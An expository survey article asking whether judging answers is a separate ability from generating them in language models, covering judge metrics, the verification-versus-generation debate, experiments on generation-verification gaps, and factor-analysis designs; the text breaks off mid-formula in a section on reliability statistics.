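# Is evaluation a separable capability from generation in language models?

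## What it means for evaluation to be a separate ability

Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can both produce answers and judge them. Generation is producing an answer, proof, program or other text in response to a task. Evaluation is judging an answer, whoever produced it, and is called verification when there is a fact of the matter, such as whether a proof is valid. A model used for evaluation is called an LLM judge. Developers use LLM judges to mark another model's exam answers, choose the better of two replies, or supply the reward from which another model learns. Researchers disagree about whether judging is a separate ability or an application of general capability.

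### Two roles and how to score them

As a generator, a model asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even might write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, add them to get 2(a + b + 1), and have a correct proof. As a judge, the same model might read another model's proof that writes both numbers as 2k + 1 and adds them to get 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1). The algebra and the conclusion are correct, but the proof is invalid because using k for both numbers covers only the case in which they are equal. A judge that checks only the conclusion will accept this proof, so the model has to follow the argument to find the error. A model that can write the first proof may still miss the error in the second.

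Researchers usually score generation by accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right. For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a story or a chat reply, they often use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers the model's output to a rival's.

Accuracy works less well for judges. If 90 of the 100 proofs in a test are valid, a judge that accepts every proof without reading it is 90% accurate. Measuring two rates separately avoids this problem. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge that accepts everything has rates of 100% and 0%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 50%. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower rate, so this judge scores zero.

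The choice of metric can greatly change how a model compares with others. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models judged 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics that experts had already marked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 leads by 9 points on a plain average of the two rates, but by almost 22 points on balanced F1 (76.0 to 54.4). A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When its explanation also had to match the experts' account of the error, the share of invalid proofs counted as correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 points.

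When a task has no objectively correct answer, researchers fall back on measuring how often a model's verdicts match those of a reference judge, either human raters or a stronger model. This score reflects any flaws in the reference judge. If human raters overrate long answers, a model that also overrates them will look like a good judge.

Comparing the two roles across models also takes a correlation, which measures whether two scores rise and fall together. For each model, take the distance of its generation score g from the average of all the models, do the same for its evaluation score e, and multiply the two distances. Then add up the products and scale the sum:

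r = Σ(g − ḡ)(e − ē) / √( Σ(g − ḡ)² × Σ(e − ē)² )

The bars mark averages, and the result lies between −1 and 1. At 1, all the models fall on a rising straight line, so a model's generation score determines its evaluation score exactly. At 0, fitting a straight line to the generation scores does not help predict the evaluation scores.

Whether evaluation is a separate ability matters in practice largely because of scalable oversight, the methods by which weaker judges, human or AI, supervise more capable systems. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes their common theme as the idea that evaluating AI systems should be easier than generating. If judging depends only on general capability, a weaker model is also a weaker judge, and any advantage the supervisor has must come from having the easier task. If judging is partly a separate ability, developers could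 find or train models that judge better than their general capability suggests. They would also have to worry about very capable models that judge badly, since ordinary benchmark scores would not reveal this weakness. Model size may matter less for judging, at least in mathematics. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) puts smaller open models only about 10% behind the frontier in balanced accuracy.

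### Difficulty, self-agreement and separability

The claim that evaluation differs from generation can mean several things, which the literature often conflates. It can concern difficulty, meaning that a model scores higher when checking answers than when producing them. The difference between the two scores is called the generation-verification gap. It can concern self-agreement, which is whether a model judges its own answer to be correct when asked. Or it can concern separability, meaning that models differ reliably in evaluation in ways that their general capability doesn't explain, which only a comparison across many models can show.

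Evaluation can be easier than generation without being a separate ability. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 at generation and 60, 70, 80 and 90 at evaluation. Their evaluation scores are higher by 25 points on average, and by 40 for the weakest model. But each evaluation score is 50 plus half the generation score, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1, and a separate test of evaluation would add no information about how these models differ.

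Now suppose the scores are 50, 55, 60 and 65 at generation and 60, 50, 65 and 55 at evaluation. Both sets average 57.5, so there is no gap overall. The products come to −18.75, 18.75, 18.75 and −18.75, which sum to zero, and the correlation is 0. Here generation tells one nothing about judging. (A short or noisy test of judging could produce the same zero by chance, which is why the definition asks for reliable differences.)

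A model's agreement with its own answers is different from its ability to evaluate them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it then accepts all 100 answers, it agrees with itself perfectly but catches none of its 40 mistakes. If it judged every answer correctly, it would accept only the 60 right ones, so it would agree with itself only 60% of the time.

### The dispute over whether checking is easier

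The strongest support for the belief that checking is easier comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be used as a generator, since one can propose candidates and test each until one passes. The difference is the computation needed for the search. Checking a four-digit code takes one test, but finding the right one may take 10,000. If the verifier judges quality only approximately, the same procedure improves the output on average but doesn't guarantee a good result.

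*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's alignment research strategy, extends the principle that evaluation is easier than generation well beyond formal problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. The essay's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By its estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This agreement is decent evidence that a brief review picks up some signal, but weaker evidence that the reviewers are right, because two committees can share a mistake. The essay also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than authenticating it, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than establishing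 that some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

A short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, disputes the principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Problems in NP are by definition ones whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP shows at most that checking is easier within that class. The post's counterexample is the halting problem. It is trivial to write a program that halts (stops running at some point), such as a single line that prints a word, but verifying that a given program halts is impossible in general because no algorithm can decide the question for every program.

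Replies under the post raise two objections to the example. The first is that the comparison is unfair, because the generator can choose an easy case while the verifier must handle any case. The second is that verification, in the sense that matters for NP, means checking a solution together with its proof. A generator that supplies a program without a proof that it halts has given an incomplete answer, and the verifier can reject it. The same reasoning applies to another example from the thread, semiprimes (products of two primes). Multiplying two primes is easy and recovering them from the product is hard, but if the generator supplies the primes, the check is easy again.

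Defenders of the post answer that the lopsidedness is the point, because an adversary also gets to choose where to hide a single flaw, so the reviewer has to search everywhere. The optimists grant this but reply that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and a second AI system could do that. One commenter finds this insufficient because confirming each flaw that comes up does not establish that none remain.

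*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying formal grammars. Producing a grammatical sentence is trivial if any will do, but producing one with a required meaning and style can be as hard as parsing, or harder. A recogniser differs because it must handle whatever input it is given, so the input sets the difficulty of its task.

The main question seems to be whether the judge may refuse work that it cannot check. If it may, checking stays easy, but the judge can accept only work that somebody can make checkable. That restriction is mild for code that comes with a formal proof, but severe for what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to hand research over to AI.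 *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a wide difference in outlook with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the single question of whether solutions are generally easy to verify, because if they are, delegation is generally workable.

Both sides' arguments concern what problems require of any solver, so they don't bear on whether evaluation is separable from generation. If every model scored 20 points higher at checking than at producing on every task, the correlation between the two scores across models would be the same as if there were no gap.

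### Experiments on the gap, 2023 to 2026

Language models brought a twist to the dispute, because for a time they looked like the opposite case: better at producing than at judging. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) turned this impression into a hypothesis. Write g for performance at generation on a task t, and u for performance at understanding it:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

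A person who generates as well as a model should understand the material noticeably better than the model does. The study measured understanding with a selective test, in which the model picked the right response from a list of candidates, and an interrogative test, in which it answered questions about a model-generated text or image. Crowd workers rated the generated responses and took the selective tests themselves to provide a human baseline.

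GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested against people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model did better than people at generating answers but worse at selecting the right one, and on 7, both models did. Selection accuracy depended heavily on the wrong options. When asked to pick the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 scored 100% if the alternatives were plainly off-topic but 19% if they were subtly wrong.

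The result is narrower than the title suggests. It compares models with people, and a model can be worse than people at selecting while still being better at selecting than at generating. This happened with images, where accuracy was higher for selecting than for generating, although the image tests used separate systems for the two roles and so provide little evidence about a single model doing both. The study also reports that selecting tracks generating more closely in people than in GPT-4. This cannot show whether models that generate better also judge better, because each point in the comparison is a task and GPT-4 is the only model.

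*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to judging answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and a small open model, Vicuna-13b, answered 905 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. The first three then judged the others' answers without seeing the correct ones. Two of the three were less accurate as judges than as answerers, mainly because they judged Vicuna's poor answers badly. GPT-3.5 judged only 33% of those correctly.

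Oh and colleagues also published counts of right and wrong verdicts on questions that the judge itself had answered correctly. The rates in the last four columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Judge | Accuracy as generator | Accuracy as judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | F1 | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 79% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 86% | 32% | 0.86 | 0.46 |
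| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 91% | 16% | 0.88 | 0.28 |

Ordinary F1 ignores the wrong answers that a judge correctly rejects. It ranks PaLM-2 as the best judge of the three models, even though PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers it saw to questions it could answer itself. Balanced F1 reverses the ranking, which then matches the models' ranking at generation. Three models are far too few to support a conclusion about separability, but they show that the choice of score can determine whether judging ability appears to follow generation ability.

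The same leniency complicates another finding. PaLM-2 accepted 89% of the correct answers to questions it had got wrong, more than either of the other judges. A judge that accepts nearly every answer would produce the same figure, so the result may not be the paradox Oh and colleagues take it to be, in which a model grades well where it lacks knowledge.

By late 2024 attention had moved to self-improvement, where a model learns from the answers of its own that it judges to be good. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use the phrase generation-verification gap for the gain that such filtering brings, which is a different quantity from a difference between two scores. If J(f) is the average accuracy of generator f, and f[w(û)] is the same generator after reweighting its answers by the scores û of verifier g, then

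gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. If a model gets a question right in 50% of its attempts, and 60% of the attempts it keeps are right, the gap is 10 points out of a possible 50, so the relative gap is 20%.

Researchers sampled 128 answers per question from base models of several families and sizes. On mathematics problems, when the verifier reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own work, even though they could solve some of the problems.

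Two other tasks bear on the older dispute. On trivia, filtering added less than one point at every size, even for a model with 72 billion parameters that answered 41% of the questions. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models improved, but the gains were large. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 started at about 9%, and filtering added 17 points. Sudoku in its general form is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. The smaller models didn't benefit, which suggests that this asymmetry helps only when a model can carry out the check.

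Song and colleagues also paired different models as generator and verifier. The gain rose with the verifier's pre-training compute when the generator was fixed, and fell when the verifier was fixed and the generator got stronger, because its errors became harder to spot. These results are what we would expect if a single general capability served both roles, but also if two distinct abilities both grew with compute, which improves nearly everything at once. The size of a gap doesn't measure separability either. In the first made-up example above, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10 as the models improve, while the correlation stays at 1.

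By 2026 the word "gap" covered findings that seemed to contradict each other. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort the gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it, and researchers can in principle trace it to particular sentences in the training data. A computational gap arises when finding an answer takes a lot of search, as in sudoku. The answers are clearly right or wrong, but the skill draws on training examples too scattered to trace. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and being able to write it. This gap is hard to measure objectively, and its sources in the training data are presumably even more scattered.

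For the factual kind, they ran a controlled experiment in which they trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with further training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. So the same training data can change generation and verification by different amounts, or change one without changing the other.

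Differences in set-up may explain why this result seems to clash with the finding of no gap on trivia. Song and colleagues had models filter their own guesses, so the wrong answers were ones the model had already found plausible. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied candidates from outside the model. They also found the gap only for facts that were common enough in the training data to recognise but too rare to recall. A test set that mixes these facts with others could easily show little gap on average.

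Davidson and colleagues also correct for guessing, which many comparisons of generation and evaluation neglect. A judge that answers yes or no at random is right half the time, while a random answer to an open question is almost never right, so raw accuracy overstates judging ability relative to generation. To correct for this, they subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the more likely verdict. On a fixed test, that score is the same for every model, so subtracting it changes the size of the gap between the two abilities but not their correlation across models.

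### Whether a model agrees with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but called "7+8=15" false when asked to judge it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a measure of how often a model agrees with itself. Asking a model whether its own answer is correct isn't enough, because a model that always says yes would get a perfect score. So on some tasks, the researchers randomly asked the model for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and counted it as consistent if its later verdict matched the request. On other tasks, the model chose between two options in random order. Guessing would score 50% on either kind of task.

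GPT-4 was consistent with itself 76% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. It was 95% on factual questions, 76% on addition and subtraction, and 52% when the model had to recognise which of two conflicting instructions a text followed. The older GPT-3.5 was slightly more consistent overall, at 79%, so consistency evidently did not just come from being a stronger model.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that even frontier models still produce answers that they then reject. They also show that some of this apparent inconsistency is harmless, because the probability of producing an answer depends on how common the answer is as well as whether it is correct. For example, a sensible speaker asked to name a noble gas says helium far more often than oganesson, but should accept both.

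Their correction starts from an idealised agent that, when asked for a correct answer, never gives one it believes to be wrong, and the reverse when asked for an incorrect answer. Let V be the probability it assigns to an answer being correct. Its chance G of giving that answer when asked for a correct one is V times the chance of picking it from among the answers it believes right. Its chance G′ of giving it when asked for an incorrect one is (1 − V) times the chance of picking it from among those it believes wrong. Dividing one by the other gives

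V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × k

where k is the ratio of the second picking chance to the first. If a familiar answer is equally tempting in both situations, k is close to 1, and log G − log G′ should then follow the model's verdicts. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models towards this relationship and raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method.

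That correlation is across different answers within one model. Separability concerns a correlation across different models, and a high value of the first does not settle the second. But if every model's verdicts followed exactly from its corrected probabilities of producing each answer, judging ability would have little room to vary independently of generating ability. The inconsistency that Li and Rodriguez describe leaves such room, but it could be noise or be about equally large in every model, and in either case good generators would still be the good judges. Testing whether they are requires scores for many models in both roles.

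## How factor analysis can tell one ability from two

A table of many language models' scores as generators and evaluators would look much like the data that the psychologist Charles Spearman collected from schoolchildren. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he reported that children who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others. At a village school, he compared three gradings of the children's intelligence with tests of how finely they could distinguish musical pitches, shades and weights. All nine correlations between gradings and tests were positive, averaging 0.38.

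At a preparatory school for boys, the correlations also followed an order. Of four school subjects, pitch discrimination correlated most strongly with classics (0.66), followed by French (0.65), English (0.54) and mathematics (0.45). The correlations of musical talent with these subjects followed nearly the same order, at 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.51. Spearman concluded that every test depends, to varying degrees, on one common function, and also on something specific to that test. The more a test depends on the common function, the more strongly it correlates with the other tests, which produces the order.

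### The common factor model

Factor analysis extends this idea to any number of common causes:

x = Λf + ε

The list x contains one language model's test scores, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the language models. The list f contains its scores on the factors, the unobserved variables that the tests have in common. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. If a test has a loading of 0.9 on its only factor, a language model one standard deviation above average on the factor will typically score 0.9 standard deviations above average on the test. ε (epsilon) is the part of the test scores that the factors don't explain, including the effects of luck, badly worded questions and any skill that only one test needs.

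Nobody observes f directly, so researchers work from the correlations between tests. The equation implies that these are

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Σ (sigma) is the table of correlations between tests, Φ (phi) is the table of correlations between factors, and Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. Ψ (psi) has the variance of each test's ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the leftover parts of different tests should be unrelated. Fitting the model means finding loadings and factor correlations that imply a table close to the observed one. When each test loads on a single factor, the correlation between two tests is just the loading of one, times the correlation between their factors, times the loading of the other.

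Principal component analysis, a more familiar way to condense many scores into a few, has no ε term. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that it therefore treats all variation as common, including errors caused by one benchmark's phrasing or answer format. This is a serious drawback when checking whether two kinds of test measure the same ability, because noise in one can make them appear to measure different abilities.

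### A worked example with four tests

Suppose many language models take two tests of generation, G₁ and G₂, and two of evaluation, E₁ and E₂. Each test has a loading of 0.9 on its own factor, generation or evaluation, and 0 on the other. The two generation tests then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as do the two evaluation tests. Each test's factor also explains 0.81 of its variance, and the remaining 0.19 is unique to that test.

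Let φ be the correlation between the generation factor and the evaluation factor. A generation test and an evaluation test correlate at 0.9 × φ × 0.9. If φ is 1, both factors rank the language models identically and every correlation is 0.81, so the two roles show only one ability. If φ is 0.7, the correlations across roles fall to 0.567:

| | G₁ | G₂ | E₁ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 1 | 0.81 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
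| G₂ | 0.81 | 1 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| E₁ | 0.567 | 0.567 | 1 | 0.81 |
| E₂ | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.81 | 1 |

Anyone with this table can work back to φ. Take two correlations that cross the roles and between them use each test once, multiply them, and divide by the product of the two correlations within roles:

φ² = [r(G₁, E₂) × r(G₂, E₁)] / [r(G₁, G₂) × r(E₁, E₂)]

The result is 0.321 / 0.656 = 0.49, the square of φ (0.7). This means the generation factor accounts for 49% of the variance in the evaluation factor, and the other 51% is separate. Separability is a matter of degree, since with a φ of 0.95 only about 10% would be separate.

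Each test's loading appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the loadings cancel. This matters because real tests are rarely equally good. If the evaluation tests are so noisy that their loadings are only 0.5, and φ is 0.7, the correlations across roles drop to 0.315 and the two evaluation tests correlate at 0.25, but the ratio is still 0.49. With the same loadings and φ at 1, the correlations across roles would be 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 between a generation benchmark and an evaluation benchmark is therefore compatible with a single ability, even though it looks like good evidence for two.

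Spearman used the square root of this ratio, with averages in place of single correlations. Two tests of Latin and two of French correlated at 0.59 across languages, 0.66 within Latin and 0.71 within French. The estimated correlation between what the Latin tests shared and what the French tests shared was 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86, so about 26% of the variance in what each language's tests shared was specific to that language. For the intelligence gradings and sensory tests at the village school, the formula gives slightly more than 1. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1, the maximum for a true correlation.

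Spearman also tried the method on a case where he knew the answer. He had a man and a woman each shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target, so the corrected correlation between them should have been 1. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. The formula gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.01.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

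An exploratory analysis estimates a loading for every test on every factor and leaves the researcher to interpret the pattern. A confirmatory analysis starts from a hypothesis and fixes some loadings in advance, as in the worked example, where each test's loading on the other role's factor was set to 0. Confirmatory analysis is usually the better choice for a question as specific as whether evaluation is separate from generation.

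One reason is that an exploratory analysis has to estimate how many factors there are, and it can miss a real one. A common method, Horn's parallel analysis, uses eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance captured by one weighted sum of the test scores, and each sum is chosen to capture as much as possible of the variance left by the earlier ones. The method keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from random data of the same size. In the four-test example with φ at 0.7, the eigenvalues are 2.94, 0.68, 0.19 and 0.19. Random data would give a second eigenvalue of about 1, so parallel analysis would keep one factor even though half the variance in evaluation is separate from generation. With five equally good tests per role, the second eigenvalue would be about 1.4, large enough for the method to keep both factors in a sample of a few hundred language models.

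Exploratory results also depend on how the factors are rotated. With two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings imply the same correlations between tests. Researchers usually rotate the factors until each test loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. Some rotations force the factors to be uncorrelated, which would be a mistake here because the correlation between the factors is what is in dispute.

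Confirmatory analysis uses fit indices to compare the correlations a model implies with the observed ones. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures improvement over a model in which all tests are unrelated, and a value of 1 is perfect. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and an implied one. Lower is better for both. According to Kearns, a model is usually considered acceptable if its CFI is at least 0.90 and its RMSEA and SRMR are at most 0.10.

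Passing these limits is weak evidence for a single ability if the tests are poor. When φ is 0.7 and all four tests have loadings of 0.9, a one-factor model fits badly, with a CFI of about 0.78 and an RMSEA of about 0.53. If the loadings are 0.5 instead, the same wrong model has a CFI of about 0.95, an RMSEA of 0.075 and an SRMR of 0.03. The two abilities are just as distinct as before, but the noisier tests correlate less with each other, so the model's errors in predicting those correlations are smaller. Comparing rival models on the same data and estimating φ with a margin of error is therefore more useful than checking whether one model passes.

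### The rival models

Four models are serious candidates for explaining scores in the two roles.

| Model | What a test score depends on, besides its own error | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | General ability | φ close to 1, with a narrow margin of error |
| Two correlated factors | Ability in the test's own role | φ clearly below 1 on several sets of tests |
| Higher-order | Narrower abilities, which in turn depend on general ability | Several narrower factors whose correlations one general factor can reproduce |
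| Bifactor with an evaluation factor | General ability, plus a separate evaluation ability for evaluation tests | Evaluation tests that still correlate with one another at equal general ability |

These models can produce the same correlations. In the worked example, a bifactor model could give the generation tests loadings of 0.9 on a general factor, and the evaluation tests loadings of 0.63 on the general factor and 0.643 on an evaluation factor unrelated to it. Two evaluation tests would then correlate at 0.63² + 0.643² = 0.81, and a generation test and an evaluation test at 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.567. These correlations match the earlier table, so no amount of data from these four tests could favour either model. The bifactor model expresses the definition of separability more directly, because its evaluation factor is exactly the reliable variation that the general factor doesn't account for.

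In the higher-order model, the correlation between two role factors likewise doesn't determine their loadings on general ability. If the factors correlate at 0.7, both loadings could be 0.837, or one could be 1 and the other 0.7. Properly testing the claim that general ability acts only through narrower abilities requires at least four narrower factors, such as separate factors for judging proofs, judging code, writing proofs and writing code.

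With larger batteries of tests, the models do make different predictions, and the bifactor model then often fits best. This is partly because it has more loadings to adjust, which can fit leftover correlations between tests whether they come from a real ability, a shared answer format or chance.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a bifactor model's advantage comes from its flexibility. They fitted several factor models to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. A bifactor model with a factor for each benchmark had a CFI of 0.84, against 0.76 for a single factor. When they shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" was a random mixture and refitted the bifactor model, its CFI was still about 0.80. About half of the improvement over a single factor therefore remained with random groups.

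Hardy and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted held-out observations. The most flexible model, a bifactor model in which the benchmark factors could correlate with one another, fitted the correlations best but predicted much worse than the ordinary bifactor model. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one, was 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary model. They warn that a complex model that fits better is not necessarily the "structural truth". An evaluation factor should therefore beat factors made from shuffled tests, and it should predict scores on judging tests that were not used in the fitting.

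### A battery that could settle the question

Suppose a researcher tests language models on writing mathematical proofs and on judging restaurant reviews, and the scores correlate only weakly. The weak correlation could reflect the difference between writing and judging or the difference between mathematics and restaurants. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced psychologists' standard approach to this problem. It describes every test as a "trait-method unit", because a test's scores reflect both the trait it is meant to measure and the procedure used to measure it. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits, each with the same set of at least two methods.

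For language models, the traits are the two roles, and subject areas can serve as the methods. A reasonable battery might cover mathematics, programming and factual questions, with two separate sets of problems in each. Each language model would solve every problem and, separately, judge a supplied answer to it. That gives 12 scores per language model and 66 correlations between the scores. The most useful comparison is between the 24 correlations that pair the same role in different subjects and the 24 that pair different roles in different subjects. If evaluation is separable, judging proofs should correlate more strongly with judging code than with writing code, after accounting for the reliability of the tests.

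The correlation between writing and judging in the same subject is less informative, because knowledge of the subject raises both scores. Suppose that in the worked example G₁ and E₁ test mathematics, while G₂ and E₂ test programming. If each test also has a loading of 0.3 on a factor for its subject, the correlations between writing and judging within a subject rise from 0.567 to 0.657. The product test then gives a φ of 0.81 if it uses those same-subject pairs, but still gives the correct 0.7 if it uses pairs from different subjects, as in the formula above.

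Campbell and Fiske illustrate the logic with social intelligence, a proposed ability that the data did not support. They use results that Robert Thorndike published in 1936 from three tests of social intelligence, one each for memory, comprehension and vocabulary, and three tests of mental alertness in the same areas. The social tests correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. Their correlations with alertness tests in different areas were slightly higher, averaging 0.33. Memory for names and faces therefore predicted sense of humour no better than it predicted general comprehension, which leaves little reason to believe that social intelligence is a separate dimension.

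Campbell and Fiske also ask that two tests of the same trait correlate more highly than two tests of different traits that share a method. They concede that measures of individual differences typically fail this criterion. It seems too strict here too, because if judging and writing proofs both depend heavily on mathematical knowledge, judging proofs could correlate more highly with writing proofs than with judging code, even if evaluation has a substantial component of its own. Marsh and colleagues have since extended the framework to correlations between latent factors, which avoids penalising a trait merely because its tests are unreliable.

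The same framework suggests several other requirements for the battery:

- All judges should see the same answers. If each language model judges its own, a better generator faces a harder test, because its remaining errors are subtler.
- Some problems should be hard to judge by solving them again. A judge can mark "What is 17 × 23?" by working out the product and comparing, so the item measures generation a second time. A long proof is better, because a valid one may look nothing like the judge's own.
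- The answer keys should be independent of the language models in the study. If GPT-4 grades the generation tests and also supplies the reference verdicts for the judging tests, resembling GPT-4 raises both scores and makes the roles look more alike than they are.
- The judging tests should use more than one format, such as accepting or rejecting single answers and choosing between two. Otherwise an apparent evaluation factor may only reflect the format.

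The last problem is especially serious because judges differ in how readily they accept answers. Campbell and Fiske note that one researcher's unwanted response habit may be another's object of study, and willingness to say yes is a good example. If all the judging tests reward strictness, strict judges will score well on all of them, which produces a factor that has little to do with telling good answers from bad. Sensitivity, written d′, is a score designed to remove this influence:

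d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(1 − true negative rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often has a d′ of 0, however lenient it is. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. On the university proofs of Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by almost 22 points in balanced F1, but the published rates give a d′ of about 1.4 for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 for Opus, so on this measure the two differed mainly in strictness.

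### Which language models take the tests

Even a perfect battery can mislead if the sample of language models is too narrow. Range restriction is the weakening of correlations when only test-takers of similar ability are compared. Spearman used it to help explain why a study of Columbia University students had found almost no relation between mental tests and course marks: the university had already selected its students for ability. If r is the correlation in the full range and u is the share of the original standard deviation that remains after selection, the restricted correlation is

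r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the two roles share one ability and every correlation in the four-test example is 0.81. If researchers keep only a subset of language models whose G₁ scores have half the original spread, the correlation between G₁ and each evaluation test falls to 0.57, about what two abilities with a φ of 0.7 would produce in an unrestricted sample. The product test still correctly gives 1, because the correlation between G₁ and G₂ falls by the same amount. But if φ is 0.7, the same selection lowers the estimate to about 0.52, because it removes variation in generation while leaving most of the variation specific to evaluation. Restriction can therefore exaggerate separability even when the analysis corrects for noisy tests. This problem is severe in studies confined to the latest frontier models.

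Small samples also make it hard to tell one ability from two. With 20 independent language models, an observed correlation of 0.567 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.81. With 200 models, the interval narrows to about 0.46 to 0.65.

Language models are rarely independent, though. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, which Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication. Suppose a sample of 200 models consists of 20 families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8. By the standard formula, the sample gives about as much information about an average score as 24 independent models would. Related models can also distort the correlations between scores. If one company trains a base model heavily on judging and the public releases 50 variants of it, that single training decision could look like a general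 evaluation factor. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac removed redundant leaderboard entries before their factor analysis, which reduced 3,862 entries to 591. Another approach is to keep the related models but include their family or submitter as a term in the analysis.

Kearns also doubts whether language models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes quickly. Unlike people, language models have a known size that strongly influences most of their scores, so a general factor may largely reflect size.

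Spearman ran into a comparable problem with age. In one of his groups, sensory discrimination had a correlation of −0.39 with intelligence after correction for measurement error. But both variables were strongly related to age, in opposite directions, and once he removed its influence the correlation became +0.41. With language models, size is more likely to raise the correlation between generation and evaluation. If size correlates at 0.9 with both a generation test and an evaluation test, and the tests correlate with each other at 0.81, removing the influence of size leaves a correlation of 0.

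Whether to make that correction depends on the purpose. A developer choosing a judge from all available models needs the uncorrected figure, which measures how well generation scores predict judging across those models, whatever the cause. Someone asking whether good generators are also good judges among models of equal size needs the corrected figure. Ideally, a study would report both.

### Reliability statistics that do not describe the judge

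Factor analysis requires an estimate of how much of a test's variation is noise. Ready-made reliability statistics often give a wrong estimate for LLM judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers, each against a ten-point checklist. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge misjudged 4.7% of the points.

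A popular statistic for yes-or-no items is KR-20, which is high when the items on a test tend to rank the test-takers in the same way. For K items with an average correlation of ρ̄ between them, it is approximately

Kρ̄ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ̄)

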